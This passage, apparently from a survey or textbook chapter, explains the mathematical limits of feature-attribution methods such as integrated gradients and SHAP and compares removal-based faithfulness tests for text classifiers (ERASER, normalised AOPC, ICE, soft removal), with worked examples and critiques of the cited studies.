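Another group of toolkits gives researchers direct access to a model's internal activity. With nnsight and TransformerLens, they can record the activity of any part of a model as it processes a text, alter it, and observe how the output changes. They often do this to look for a *circuit*, a set of internal components said to carry out a particular task. SAELens is for training *sparse autoencoders*, separate networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a small number of active features, in the hope that each stands for something people can recognise, such as legal language or the names of countries. Neuronpedia is a website for browsing such features together with the texts that activate them. In their comparison of these tools, Poché and colleagues list metrics for SAELens and Neuronpedia but not for nnsight or TransformerLens. This is reasonable,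 since those two only provide access, and any claims about why a model behaved as it did come from their users. Researchers who name a feature claim that the name fits whatever activates it, and those who propose a circuit claim that its components produce the behaviour, which others can test by switching those components off.

*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) combines attribution maps from Inseq with circuits built from sparse features. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, switching off the identified features and connections changed the probability of the output much more than switching off random ones. This is evidence that the components matter to the output, though not that their labels are right. ELIA also uses a second language model to write a plain-language account of each analysis. A "faithfulness" check confirmed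 between 86.8% and 100% of the statements, depending on the type of analysis. But the check compares the statements with the data from the analysis, so an account could score 100% by accurately describing a saliency map that is wrong about the model.

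## Mathematical limits on what attribution scores can show

Sundararajan and colleagues had no known correct attributions to check a method against, so they argued from axioms, properties that any reasonable attribution method should have. If people agree on the axioms beforehand, they might trust a method that satisfies them without knowing the model's reasons. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) describes the ideal as a set of axioms that only one method satisfies.

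The axiom of *completeness* requires the scores to add up to F(x) − F(x′), the change in the model's output from the baseline x′ to the real input x. Each score is for a single number in x, such as an applicant's income, the brightness of a pixel or one number in an embedding. *Linearity* requires that if a model F combines two others as F = b·G + c·H, each score for F is b times the score for G plus c times the score for H. For example, if a model averages the outputs of two classifiers, each of its scores must be the average of the two classifiers' scores.

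Integrated gradients and SHAP satisfy both axioms, completeness and linearity, although SHAP usually compares the output with an average over many background inputs rather than with one baseline. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad are linear but not complete. The gradient map in AllenNLP Interpret is neither linear nor complete, because the toolkit takes the norm of each gradient.

Sundararajan and colleagues used two further axioms. An input that the function ignores must score zero, and two networks with the same outputs for all inputs must get the same scores. They cite a proof from the economics of cost sharing that scores satisfying these four axioms must come from adding up gradients along a path from the baseline to the input, or from averaging the results over several such paths. Integrated gradients use the straight path, the only single path that always gives interchangeable inputs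 equal scores. The Shapley value is an average over several paths and can divide the same output differently.

The requirement that networks with the same outputs get the same scores is also hard to reconcile with faithfulness, which concerns how a model reached its prediction. If the clock and pizza networks had produced exactly the same outputs, a method that met this requirement would have given them the same scores, even though one added angles and the other took midpoints. Such a method can at best describe the function a network computes, not how the network computes it.

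*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey, treats it as an advantage that a method can satisfy axioms regardless of the model or dataset. This also means that one can establish the axioms without looking at a trained model. According to the survey, asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. Agreement between methods isn't strong evidence that they are correct either, since the existing axioms tend to produce similar attributions, as *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows formally.

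### Two functions of one variable

When there is only one input, completeness requires its score to be F(x) − F(x′), where x′ is the baseline, so every complete method gives the same score. For x = 1 and x′ = 0, that score is F(1) − F(0).

The function f(x) = x(1 − x) equals 0 at both points, so the score is 0. Integrated gradients reach this by cancellation, because the gradient is positive on the first half of the path and negative on the second:

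(1 − 0) × ∫₀¹ (1 − 2α) dα = 0

But the slope at x = 1 is −1, so a small increase in x lowers the output by about the same amount. The input therefore matters even though its score is 0.

The function f(x) = min(2x, 1) has the opposite problem. Its gradient is 2 until α reaches 0.5 and 0 after that, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1. Yet the function is flat near x = 1, and x could fall to 0.5 without changing the output.

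It helps to put these next to a few other functions:

| Function | Score at x = 1, baseline 0 | Slope at x = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (constant) | 0 | 0 |
| x(1 − x) | 0 | −1 |
| x | 1 | 1 |
| min(2x, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| 3x − 2x² | 1 | −1 |

If the score is 1, the output may rise, stay flat or fall when x increases slightly, so we can't recover the slope even from an exactly computed score.

Sundararajan and colleagues used a function with the same shape as min(2x, 1) to argue the opposite, that the gradient of 0 is the problem. The two views are compatible because the score of 1 is how much the output changed from the baseline, while the gradient of 0 is the effect of a small change at the current input. Mistakes arise when someone uses one of these quantities to answer a question about the other.

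### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that the same difficulty affects models with many inputs. They treat the user's question as a hypothesis test between two claims about how the model behaves around a particular input. One might be that changing feature *j* within some range has no effect on the output, and the other that it changes the output by at least a certain amount. The user sees only the attribution scores and chooses between the claims with a rule such as "conclude that the feature matters if its score is above 0.2".

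Two numbers measure the quality of the rule. Its *sensitivity* is the probability that the user correctly concludes that the feature matters, in the worst case among models for which it does. Its *specificity* is the probability that the user correctly concludes that it doesn't matter, in the worst case among models for which it doesn't. A user could ignore the scores and answer "it matters" at random with probability *p*, which gives a sensitivity of *p* and a specificity of 1 − *p*. The theorem is that for any complete and linear method, and any rule,

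specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

so no rule has a better worst case than random guessing. A rule with a sensitivity of 90% has a specificity of at most 10%.

The functions in the table are enough to prove this for one variable. Suppose the user's rule answers "it matters" with probability *q* when the score is 1. Both x and min(2x, 1) score 1, so the rule must treat them alike. Then x limits the rule's sensitivity to at most *q*, and min(2x, 1) limits its specificity to at most 1 − *q*.

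The same argument extends to many features if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature. Each feature's score then depends only on its own function, because the attribution method is linear and gives ignored inputs a score of zero. By completeness, the score equals the difference between that function's values at the input and at the baseline. We can therefore give the score any value by changing the function elsewhere while leaving it the same around the input.

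This argument needs two assumptions:

- The class of possible models must be rich enough to contain the bent functions. Neural networks easily meet this condition. Linear models don't, because their slope near the input is their slope everywhere, and the score reveals it.
- The baseline, or at least some of SHAP's background inputs, must lie outside the region that the user is asking about. If someone with a one-variable model wants to know what would happen if x moved all the way to the baseline, the score is exactly the answer.

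Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to the search for *spurious features*, those that a model should not be using. For example, a developer might suspect that an X-ray classifier relies on a hospital's marker in the corner of the image. The marker can have a high score even if the classifier doesn't respond to changes in it, as with min(2x, 1), and a score of zero even if the classifier does, as with x(1 − x). They also apply the theorem to *recourse*, advising people how to change an unfavourable decision. If 3x − 2x² were a lender's model, the applicant's x would have a score of 1, but raising x slightly would make approval less likely.

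The theorem doesn't cover the plain gradient, because the gradient is not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the gradient can succeed on questions about the effect of very small changes, which it measures directly. The theorem still applies when users process the scores of a complete and linear method. Rankings, saliency maps and the L2 norm that AllenNLP Interpret takes of integrated gradients are all computed from those scores, so any rule for drawing conclusions from them is also a rule applied to the scores.

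The theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not show how the methods perform on models that people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested attributions for neural networks trained on images and on tabular data (tables of records with numerical features). They varied the threshold of the rule and plotted the rate of correct detections against the rate of false alarms. Random guessing gives a diagonal line on such a plot, and the results for complete and linear methods were close to that line. This suggests that the theorem is relevant to trained models as well as contrived functions. The experiments did not include text.

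### Explanations as local approximations

Completeness is not the only source of trouble, because any simple summary of a complicated function has to leave something out. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that eight attribution methods can be understood as fitting a simple linear model *g* to the real model *f* around an input x₀. In their notation,

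g* = the *g* that minimises the average of ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ) over changes ξ

where ℓ measures the mismatch between the two models when the input changes by ξ. The methods differ in which changes they consider and how they measure the mismatch. SmoothGrad adds random noise to every feature and compares gradients. The plain gradient is its limit as the noise shrinks to nothing. Integrated gradients scale the whole input by a random factor between 0 and 1 (with a baseline of zero) and also compare gradients. LIME and SHAP switch features on and off and compare outputs.

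A linear approximation can be accurate for some changes to the input and inaccurate for others. For example, a flat line at 1 fits the function min(2x, 1) exactly near the input x = 1, but it gives 1 at the baseline x = 0, where the true value is 0. The line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) is correct at both the baseline and the input, but its slope is wrong near the input.

Han and colleagues generalise this into a "no free lunch" theorem. Let d(f, G) be the smallest worst-case error, over all inputs, that any model in the simple class G could achieve in approximating the model f. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is another in which its largest error is at least d(f, G). If f is itself linear, d(f, G) is zero and the theorem doesn't guarantee any error. The result is also fairly weak for complicated models, because the other neighbourhood may contain only inputs that the user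 doesn't care about. In practice, nobody can name the best method without first specifying which changes to the input are of interest.

They illustrated this with a neural network that predicts life expectancy from 20 facts about a country. For 100 test cases, they altered the features that each method had rated least important, which should barely change the prediction if the ratings are right. Which methods did best depended on how the features were altered. LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and two related methods did best when the features were replaced with zero, while SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best when random noise was added.

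### Correlated features and retrained models

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved a limit of another kind, which concerns what happens when someone trains the same type of model again. They consider rankings of features by their overall importance to a model, for example their average absolute SHAP value across a dataset, and define three desirable properties:

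- A ranking is *faithful* to a model if it places feature *j* above feature *k* whenever the model's score for *j* is higher.
- It is *stable* if the same ranking applies to every model that the training procedure might produce.
- It is *complete* if it decides every pair of features, with no ties. (This has nothing to do with scores adding up to the output.)

When two features, *j* and *k*, carry nearly the same information, a model can rely mostly on either without losing much accuracy, and the random seed used in training may determine which. Suppose *j* has the higher attribution score in the model from one training run, and *k* has the higher score in the model from another. A complete ranking must place one feature above the other, and a stable ranking must keep the same order for both models. No ranking can therefore be complete, stable and faithful to both models.

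The theorem assumes that such opposed models exist for every pair of features in a correlated group, which Caraker and colleagues call the *Rashomon property*. They checked the theorem with Lean, a program that verifies proofs line by line, and the central result needs no other assumption. They also used Lean to verify that the property follows when the training procedure treats the correlated features symmetrically. The project contains 305 checked theorems and lemmas, some of which rest on 16 axioms, including idealised assumptions about how particular kinds of model divide their reliance between features. The proof can't establish that a real dataset satisfies the premise, so Caraker and colleagues retrained models to test it.

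In a breast cancer dataset, the perimeter and area of cell nuclei have a correlation of 0.98, and their order of importance flipped at a rate of 48% across 50 models. Of 77 public datasets, 68% contained at least one correlated pair whose order changed in more than 10% of 20 training runs. Correlation alone does not make the order unstable. In data from the lender Lending Club, three pairs of features were correlated, but their order was stable because one feature in each pair was clearly more important.

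Their remedy is to average the scores over many models, 25 or more, and accept ties between interchangeable features. This is sensible for a scientist who wants to know which measurements predict cancer. It is less useful to a developer who wants to know why one deployed model made one prediction, because the average describes a population of models, most of which the developer isn't using. The developer can simply give up stability and explain the model at hand, whose ranking doesn't change until someone retrains it. The theorem is therefore a warning against treating one model's ranking as a fact about the data, and no obstacle to explaining that model. (Caraker and colleagues describe the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues as proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. That is a mistake, since integrated gradients have both.)

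### How users can avoid the limits

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem is a worst-case result that applies to users who have only the scores. Someone who can also run the model can do much better. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely, then querying the model directly by choosing the feature and range of interest, sampling inputs within that range, and observing the model's outputs. They prove that enough queries will answer the question reliably.

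Repeated runs take little compute for a small network and a lot for a large language model. But many questions about text are narrower than the general case. For example, we can run the classifier once to find out whether changing the rating in a particular review from 7/10 to 4/10 would make the prediction negative. Attribution scores might still help us decide which of many possible edits to try. If they led us to a bad choice, we would waste a run but not draw a false conclusion.

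Extra knowledge about the model can also help. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, study how much an explanation narrows down what the model could be. They start with all functions that match the model's prediction for one input, then keep only those that would receive the same explanation. They call the explanation *informative* if the remaining set is less complex, by a standard measure of how easily a set of functions can fit random noise. If the model could be any differentiable function, its gradient at one point is not informative, because the function could still do almost anything elsewhere. SHAP is not informative if the model could be any decision tree.

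Both become informative under stronger assumptions, such as limits on how steep and curved the function can be or on the depth of the tree. Alternatively, the developer can vouch that the explanation holds throughout a region around the input. Günther and colleagues think that explanations without such additions are meaningless for auditing. The situation these theorems describe is close to that of an auditor who must rely on a company's scores without access to the model, but not to that of a developer debugging their own classifier.

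### From continuous inputs to text

Most of these results assume that inputs can vary continuously, as incomes and pixels do. Embeddings are also continuous, so the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues covers questions about small shifts in an embedding, but hardly anyone wants to know about those. Developers ask what would happen if a word were removed or replaced, which is a jump between separate points.

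Bilodeau and colleagues say that a rich enough set of discrete inputs could be handled the same way, and a small example supports this. Let x₁ and x₂ be 1 if a word is present and 0 if it is absent. The capped sum min(x₁ + x₂, 1) and the plain average (x₁ + x₂)/2 both equal 1 when both words are present, and integrated gradients and the Shapley value give each word ½ in both cases. But deleting one word leaves the capped sum at 1 and lowers the average to ½, so the answer to the developer's question differs even though the scores are the same. Replacements are harder still, because if a method tests the model only on versions of a review with words missing, its scores can't show what the model would do if "outstanding" became "decent".

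Han and colleagues go further and call methods based on continuous noise invalid for discrete inputs. They add that none of the eight methods suits discrete inputs in general, although those that switch features on and off, such as LIME and SHAP, suit inputs that are either present or absent. "Invalid" is fair if the aim is to describe how the network responds to words, because nearly all the points at which SmoothGrad and integrated gradients compute gradients correspond to no text, but it is too strong if the aim is to describe the network as a function of its embeddings.

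The evidence on retraining is also thinner for text. Caraker and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, five times on film-review sentences and ranked tokens by how much attention they received. The order was unstable for 14.5% of pairs of neighbouring tokens. For "not" and "bad", the disagreement rate was 40%, but one dissenting model out of five would be enough to produce that rate if they counted disagreements between pairs of models. They call the result preliminary because attention weights lack properties that parts of their theory require. They also tested 50 tree-based models that used word frequencies on newsgroup posts, and the highest-scoring word was unstable for 60% of documents. Those models ignore word order, so the figure may not carry over to language models.

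## Tests that remove words from the input

Anyone who can run a model can check its attribution scores directly. If an explanation attributes a review's positive label to "outstanding" and "7/10", we can remove those words, run the classifier again and measure how far the probability of "positive" falls. Most automatic tests of faithfulness for text work this way. They are easy to run, but their results depend heavily on how the test removes words and how the model handles the damaged text.

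### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The two standard measures come from *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven datasets in which people have marked the passages that support each answer. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives its predicted label for the text x, and let r be the words that an explanation marks as important. Then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

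sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Suppose the probability of "positive" is 0.95 for the whole review, 0.30 without the marked words and 0.90 for the marked words alone. Comprehensiveness is 0.65 (higher is better) and sufficiency is 0.05 (lower is better). Either number is negative when removing part of the text makes the model more confident.

An explanation can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For the capped sum min(x₁ + x₂, 1) at (1, 1), an explanation that marks only x₁ has a perfect sufficiency score of 0, because keeping only x₁ leaves the output at 1. Its comprehensiveness is also 0, the worst possible score for this function, because removing x₁ also leaves the output at 1.

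Attribution methods score every token, so the test also needs a cut-off for how many to remove. DeYoung and colleagues remove the highest-scoring 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and average the drops in probability. They call this average the *area over the perturbation curve* because it corresponds to the area between the original probability and the falling curve on a graph. The toolkit ferret averages over ten steps from 10% to 100%, so its scores are not comparable with ERASER's, even for the same model and text.

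As a point of reference, DeYoung and colleagues also computed both measures for random scores, averaged over 10 runs. These are their results for film reviews and for e-SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither:

| Source of the scores | Film reviews: comprehensiveness | Film reviews: sufficiency | e-SNLI: comprehensiveness | e-SNLI: sufficiency |
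| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

All three methods clearly beat random scores on film reviews. On e-SNLI, the words with the most attention were less sufficient than random words, and the gradient was only slightly better than random. Readers need the last row to see that 0.472 is a poor result. DeYoung and colleagues did not test such differences for statistical significance or claim that these measures were the best possible.

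A third measure is agreement with leave-one-out scores, which are the drops in probability when each token disappears on its own. Attanasio and colleagues compute it in ferret as Kendall's τ, a correlation between two rankings:

τ = (pairs of tokens in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

τ compares a method's ranking of the words with the leave-one-out ranking, and ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. On the example sentence "Great movie for a great nap!", the plain gradient had the second-best comprehensiveness (0.34) and sufficiency (0.21) of the six methods, but a τ of 0.05. These measures can conflict partly because leave-one-out is itself an attribution method, which would get a τ of 1 by definition. A high τ is therefore evidence of faithfulness only if we already trust leave-one-out.

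### Comparing scores across models

A researcher who has trained a model to be more interpretable will naturally want to show that its explanations have better comprehensiveness than those of an ordinary model. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, found eleven studies from leading venues that compare models in this way, and argued that the comparison is invalid. They showed this first with two functions whose true attributions we know:

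A(x) = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄

B(x) = 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄

With all four inputs at 1, both functions equal 1, and each input contributes its weight. Removing A's inputs one at a time, largest weight first, lowers the output by a total of 0.4, then 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75. For B, the drops are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.90. The explanations are equally correct, but B gets a higher score because it relies mostly on one input.

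Interactions between inputs matter even more. Edin and colleagues also compared a function that needs either of two inputs with one that needs both:

C(x) = 0.7(x₁ or x₂) + 0.3(x₃ or x₄)

D(x) = 0.7(x₁ and x₂) + 0.3(x₃ and x₄)

Across all orders of removal, the average drop ranged from 0.325 to 0.6 for C and from 0.65 to 0.925 for D, so the worst possible explanation of D gets a better comprehensiveness score than the best possible explanation of C.

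Their solution is to measure where a score lies between the lowest and highest scores that are possible for that model and text:

normalised score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

The correct explanations of A and B both get a normalised comprehensiveness of 1. The limits also vary widely between trained models. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible score averaged about 0.3 for one classifier and 0.8 for another, so a raw score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first and poor for the second.

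Across five sets of longer texts, normalisation often changed which model appeared to have the most faithful explanations. The Kendall correlation between model rankings before and after normalisation was as low as 0.25 for comprehensiveness and 0.43 for sufficiency. The rankings of attribution methods changed much less, with correlations between 0.81 and 0.99. This is expected because normalisation preserves the order of two explanations of the same prediction and can change their order only after averaging over many texts. Someone choosing between LIME and integrated gradients for one model can therefore usually skip normalisation.

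Finding the limits takes a lot of computation. The words of a 12-word text can be removed in 479,001,600 different orders, so for longer texts Edin and colleagues used beam search to follow only the most promising ones. With BERT, the search took about a minute for a text of 100 tokens and about ten minutes for one of 512. For models that classify news by topic, it had to follow 1,000 orders at a time instead of 5 before the limits stabilized.

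Even a normalised score depends on how the model responds to texts with missing words. If some order of removal happens to disrupt the model's prediction early, that order sets the highest score, and an explanation that correctly identifies the important words may score well below it.

### Confident predictions from one or two words

The main objection to removal tests is that they run the model on *off-distribution* inputs, which are unlike anything it was trained on. If a classifier was trained only on complete reviews, its output for a review with half the words removed may be weak evidence of how it classifies complete ones.

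Feng and colleagues applied Input Reduction, which keeps deleting the least important word for as long as the prediction stays the same. They tested models on three tasks: answering questions about a passage, answering questions about a picture, and judging whether a second sentence follows from a first. They shortened only the question or the second sentence. On average, 2.27 words remained in the passage questions, 2.30 in the picture questions, and 1.50 in the second sentences. The models' confidence fell only slightly on the passage and sentence tasks, and it rose on the picture questions.

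In one example, the passage says that Nikola Tesla spent John Jacob Astor's money on his Colorado Springs experiments. When the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was cut to "did", the model still answered correctly, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. As an explanation, "did" would have a sufficiency of 0.78 − 0.91 = −0.13, which is better than the whole question's score of 0.

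Feng and colleagues tested whether the fragments meant anything to people by giving crowd workers 200 examples per task that the models had answered correctly. One group saw the originals and another saw the reduced versions. On the passage questions, the workers' score for overlap with the correct answer fell from 80.6 to 31.7 out of 100. Their accuracy on the picture questions fell from 76.1% to 40.6%. On the sentence pairs, accuracy fell from 76.4% to 27.7% when the second sentence followed from the first, but hardly changed when the sentences were unrelated. Other workers, asked to choose between the reduced version and a random selection of the same number of words, had little preference for the reduced version, picking it between 42% and 62% of the time, depending on the task.

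Feng and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence. Ordinary training does not lower a model's confidence on fragments. They trained the models further to give uncertain predictions on reduced inputs, which left accuracy on complete inputs nearly unchanged. After this training, the Tesla question shrank only to "spend Astor money on ?", and the average length of reduced passage questions rose from 2.27 to 4.97 words.

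The workers' confusion is evidence about plausibility, but a fragment that confuses people may still reflect how the model works. When Feng and colleagues gave 150 reduced sentences to a model with a different design, it made the same prediction in 81.3% of cases. This suggests that many of the remaining words are cues that both models learned from the data. The model that answered "did" may also have relied mostly on the passage, like the model that Ju and colleagues tested with empty questions.

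In a clearer example of what can go wrong, a passage states where the Panthers and the Broncos practised before the Super Bowl, and the question is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" The algorithm first removed "Broncos", the only word that identifies the team. The model's answer remained correct, and its confidence stayed at about 0.9. A removal test would therefore count "Broncos" as unimportant. But if replacing it with "Panthers" changed the answer to the other team's practice ground, we would have to conclude that the model does use the word. Both results are possible because deletion only tests what the model does when the question doesn't name a team.

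A word's importance can also change as the text gets shorter. In the question "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks contest?", "advertisement" had the highest leave-one-out score at the second step and the lowest at the third, after only one other word was removed. Comprehensiveness tests normally remove words in a fixed order, based on scores for the full text. An explanation meant only for the full text can therefore lose points for failing to describe the shortened versions.

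### What to put in place of a removed word

A common argument against removing words is that the strangeness of the resulting input might explain the drop in confidence, the same worry Sundararajan and colleagues had about scrambled images. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, found this argument too weak. There is no doubt that replacing the words caused the drop for the trained model being tested, since a model that could handle such inputs would be a different model.

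Their own objection is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, but these scores also depend on how training was set up. Suppose someone trains BERT to classify single words as positive or negative, then measures each word's importance by replacing it with BERT's mask token, a placeholder for missing text. Every importance score depends on the model's prediction for the mask token. Because that token never appeared in the sentiment data, the prediction depends largely on the model's starting point and on training settings such as the random seed, and so do the scores.

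How serious this is depends on the *removal operator*, the way in which the test takes a word out. Hase and colleagues compared five:

| Removal operator | What the model receives |
| --- | --- |
| Deletion | A shorter text without the words |
| Mask token | The text with a placeholder for each word |
| Zero vector | The text with all-zero embeddings for the words |
| Attention mask | The full text, with the model's attention to the words switched off |
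| Marginalisation | Many versions with likely words in the gaps, whose predictions the test averages |

Researchers compared five ways of removing tokens from the input. They trained BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, on two datasets with ten random seeds each, then removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens and measured accuracy. Each method removed the same tokens, so the researchers took a larger loss of accuracy as a sign that the resulting inputs were further off-distribution. The mask token and the attention mask reduced accuracy least. For BERT on film-review sentences, accuracy was up to 10.45 points lower with the zero vector than with the mask token. For RoBERTa, it was up to 4.72 points lower with deletion than with the attention mask.

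Marginalisation was often more than 10 points worse than the best operator, which is surprising because it produces the most natural text. Accuracy may be misleading here, because a language model that fills a gap in a film review may well choose a fluent word with the wrong sentiment, and a classifier that responds to this word is working normally.

A newer attribution method uses the same idea in a more exact form. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, score a token in a prompt by

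log [ P(response | prompt) / P(response | prompt with that token unknown) ]

The denominator is the average probability of the response over every token in the vocabulary, with each token weighted by the probability the model assigns it at that position given the rest of the prompt. This gives little weight to absurd inputs. But a token that the context makes almost certain, such as "York" in a prompt about "New York City", would score close to zero however much the response depends on it, because the average hardly differs from the original probability.

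Hase and colleagues' own remedy was to add a copy of each training text with most of its words missing, so that such inputs were no longer new to the model. Accuracy fell by an average of only 0.7 points on complete texts and rose by up to 22.9 points on cut texts. Faithfulness scores also changed, even though the same search procedure chose the words. Comprehensiveness on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, fell from 55.8 to 31.6 on a scale of 0 to 100, and sufficiency on SNLI worsened from −1.5 to 15.4. The retrained model is a different model, so its scores are not corrected scores for the original, but the changes show that a large part of a removal score can depend on whether the model was trained on incomplete texts.

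Hase and colleagues also found that it is easy to get good scores without an attribution method, using a random search that tries different sets of words and keeps the one with the best score. Every method was allowed the same number of passes through the model, typically 1,000. On sufficiency, random search beat LIME in nine of ten comparisons, by up to 21.5 points. Hase and colleagues' own search algorithm did best, and they concluded that better search produces better explanations. But a search that optimises sufficiency looks for any words that keep the model confident, and Feng and colleagues' results show that "did" can be such a word. The conclusion is therefore only as reliable as the measure, which Hase and colleagues trust only for models trained with their modified method.

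### ICE and the comparison with random words

In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) instead left the model unchanged. They tested whether an explanation's words do better than random words, and whether the result holds under another removal operator. If the random words are removed in the same way, a general loss of confidence on strange inputs should affect both sides of the comparison.

Their test keeps the 20% of tokens with the highest scores, applies the operator to the rest and computes how much of the prediction survives:

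retention = (s(kept) − s(empty)) / (s(full) − s(empty))

where s is the model's score for its prediction on the kept words, an empty input or the full text. The test then repeats this with 50 random sets containing the same number of tokens. The *win rate* is the share of random sets that the explanation beats, averaged over 500 texts per dataset.

Basu and Chakraborty illustrate this with the phrase "a gorgeous witty seductive movie". The model's score for "positive" is 0.78 for the full phrase and 0.50 for an empty input, and the explanation marks "gorgeous" and "seductive". One operator, deletion, leaves only those two words, and the score is 0.72. The other, *retrieval infill*, replaces the remaining words with tokens from other texts in the dataset, avoiding those that give away the label. The model then receives "gorgeous a seductive an", and the score is 0.61:

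deletion: (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 0.22 / 0.28 ≈ 79%

replacement: (0.61 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 0.11 / 0.28 ≈ 39%

The same two words keep 79% of the signal under one operator, with a win rate of 92%, and 39% under the other, with a win rate of 68%. Basu and Chakraborty label these results "faithful" and "weakly faithful", although their own thresholds count any win rate above 60% as faithful. For a single text, even a 92% win rate is not significant at the usual 5% level. If 4 of the 50 random sets do at least as well as the explanation, Basu and Chakraborty's formula gives a p-value of (1 + 4) / (50 + 1) ≈ 0.098, so the evidence has to come from averaging over many texts.

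They tested seven language models with up to 8 billion parameters on four English tasks: sentiment in short sentences (SST-2), sentiment in long reviews (IMDB), e-SNLI and news topics. For attention scores, this gave 28 combinations of model and task. They treated a win rate above 55% as positive evidence of faithfulness, and changing the operator moved five of the 28 results across this threshold:

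| Model and task | Win rate with deletion | Win rate with replacement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, SST-2 | 60.6% | 52.4% |
| DeepSeek 7B, SST-2 | 62.2% | 53.9% |
| LFM2, news topics | 57.0% | 51.1% |
| Llama 3.2, e-SNLI | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.1, IMDB | 52.5% | 75.3% |

The largest gap between the two win rates was 44 points, for Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, where attention looks excellent under deletion and worse than random under replacement. But the gap was less than 5 points in 17 of the 28 combinations, and all four gaps of more than 10 points involved the two Llama models on IMDB or e-SNLI. Three of the five results in the table moved by less than 9 points and changed category because they were already close to the threshold.

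Neither operator is consistently stricter. On IMDB, replacement gave higher win rates for four of the seven models. Basu and Chakraborty think this is because deleting 80% of a long review damages it severely, while replacement keeps its length. They recommend reporting both operators and treating the gap between their results as a measure of uncertainty. This is sensible, but two operators may be too few. When they tried mask tokens on GPT-2, the win rate for attention on SST-2 was about 13%, compared with 60% under deletion. GPT-2 was never trained with mask tokens, but BERT was, which probably explains why Hase and colleagues found mask tokens to be among the best operators. The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the operator. For GPT-2 on SST-2, attention had a win rate of 72.7% with one prompt and 43.4% with another.

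Basu and Chakraborty's other main finding is that explanations often did worse than random words. When words were deleted, they did so in 18 of 56 combinations of model, task and attribution method, and 14 of the 18 involved gradients. In four examples from Llama 3.1, the gradient method ranked a word such as "a" highest, instead of the adjectives that carried the sentiment, and the explanation beat none of the random sets. Basu and Chakraborty call any win rate below 50% "anti-faithful" and warn that such explanations actively mislead users.

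Probably only about half of the 18 results are statistically secure. Nine of them are between 45% and 50%, seven are between 40% and 45%, and only two are below 40% (39.1% and 29.5%). Basu and Chakraborty give no confidence intervals for these 18 results, but they do give one for GPT-2's gradients on German text, where the win rate was 34.2% and the interval was 28.7% to 39.7%, about 5.5 points either way. With a similar margin, the nine results above 45% could be due to chance, and the next seven would be just outside the range that chance could explain. The 50% threshold is also slightly too high, because a tie doesn't count as a win. If an explanation marks one word in a five-word text, on average a fifth of the random sets will contain the same word, so even a randomly chosen explanation would win only about 40% of the time. The effect is small for longer texts. The most secure result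 below 50% is not from the English tests but from French reviews, on which GPT-2's attention scores had a win rate of 15.8%, with an interval of 11.2% to 20.4%.

Basu and Chakraborty compared ICE with ERASER's approach on 120 combinations of models, reasoning tasks and measures. They counted a raw ERASER-style score as positive if it was above 0.5, and a win rate as positive if it was above 55%. The two results disagreed in 53 cases (44%), and in 49 of these only the raw score was positive. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on SST-2, comprehensiveness was 0.86 but the win rate was only 20%. Removing almost anything lowered the model's confidence, so a large drop did not indicate a good explanation.

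This is a good argument for a random baseline but a weaker criticism of ERASER. The test removed sentences from a model's written reasoning, not words from the input. DeYoung and colleagues never proposed 0.5 as a pass mark, and they published random scores alongside their own results. ICE adds a formal test and the second operator.

### Soft removal

Some researchers try to avoid badly damaged texts by removing words at random, with probabilities that depend on the words' scores. In this *soft removal*, a token with a score of 0.8 has an 80% chance of keeping its embedding and otherwise gets an embedding of zeros. Researchers don't have to choose a cut-off, and the test uses the size of every score as well as the ranking. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) credit the idea to Zhao and Aletras (2023). In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, they base their claim that a new attribution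 method is more faithful than its rivals on measures of this kind.

The measures compare the model's probabilities for the next token before and after removal. Let Δ(kept) be the distance between the two sets of probabilities when high-scoring tokens tend to stay, Δ(removed) the distance when they tend to go, and Δ(zero) the distance when every embedding is zero. Then

soft sufficiency = max(0, Δ(zero) − Δ(kept)) / Δ(zero)

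soft comprehensiveness = Δ(removed) / Δ(zero)

Higher is better for both, unlike in ERASER, where low sufficiency is good.

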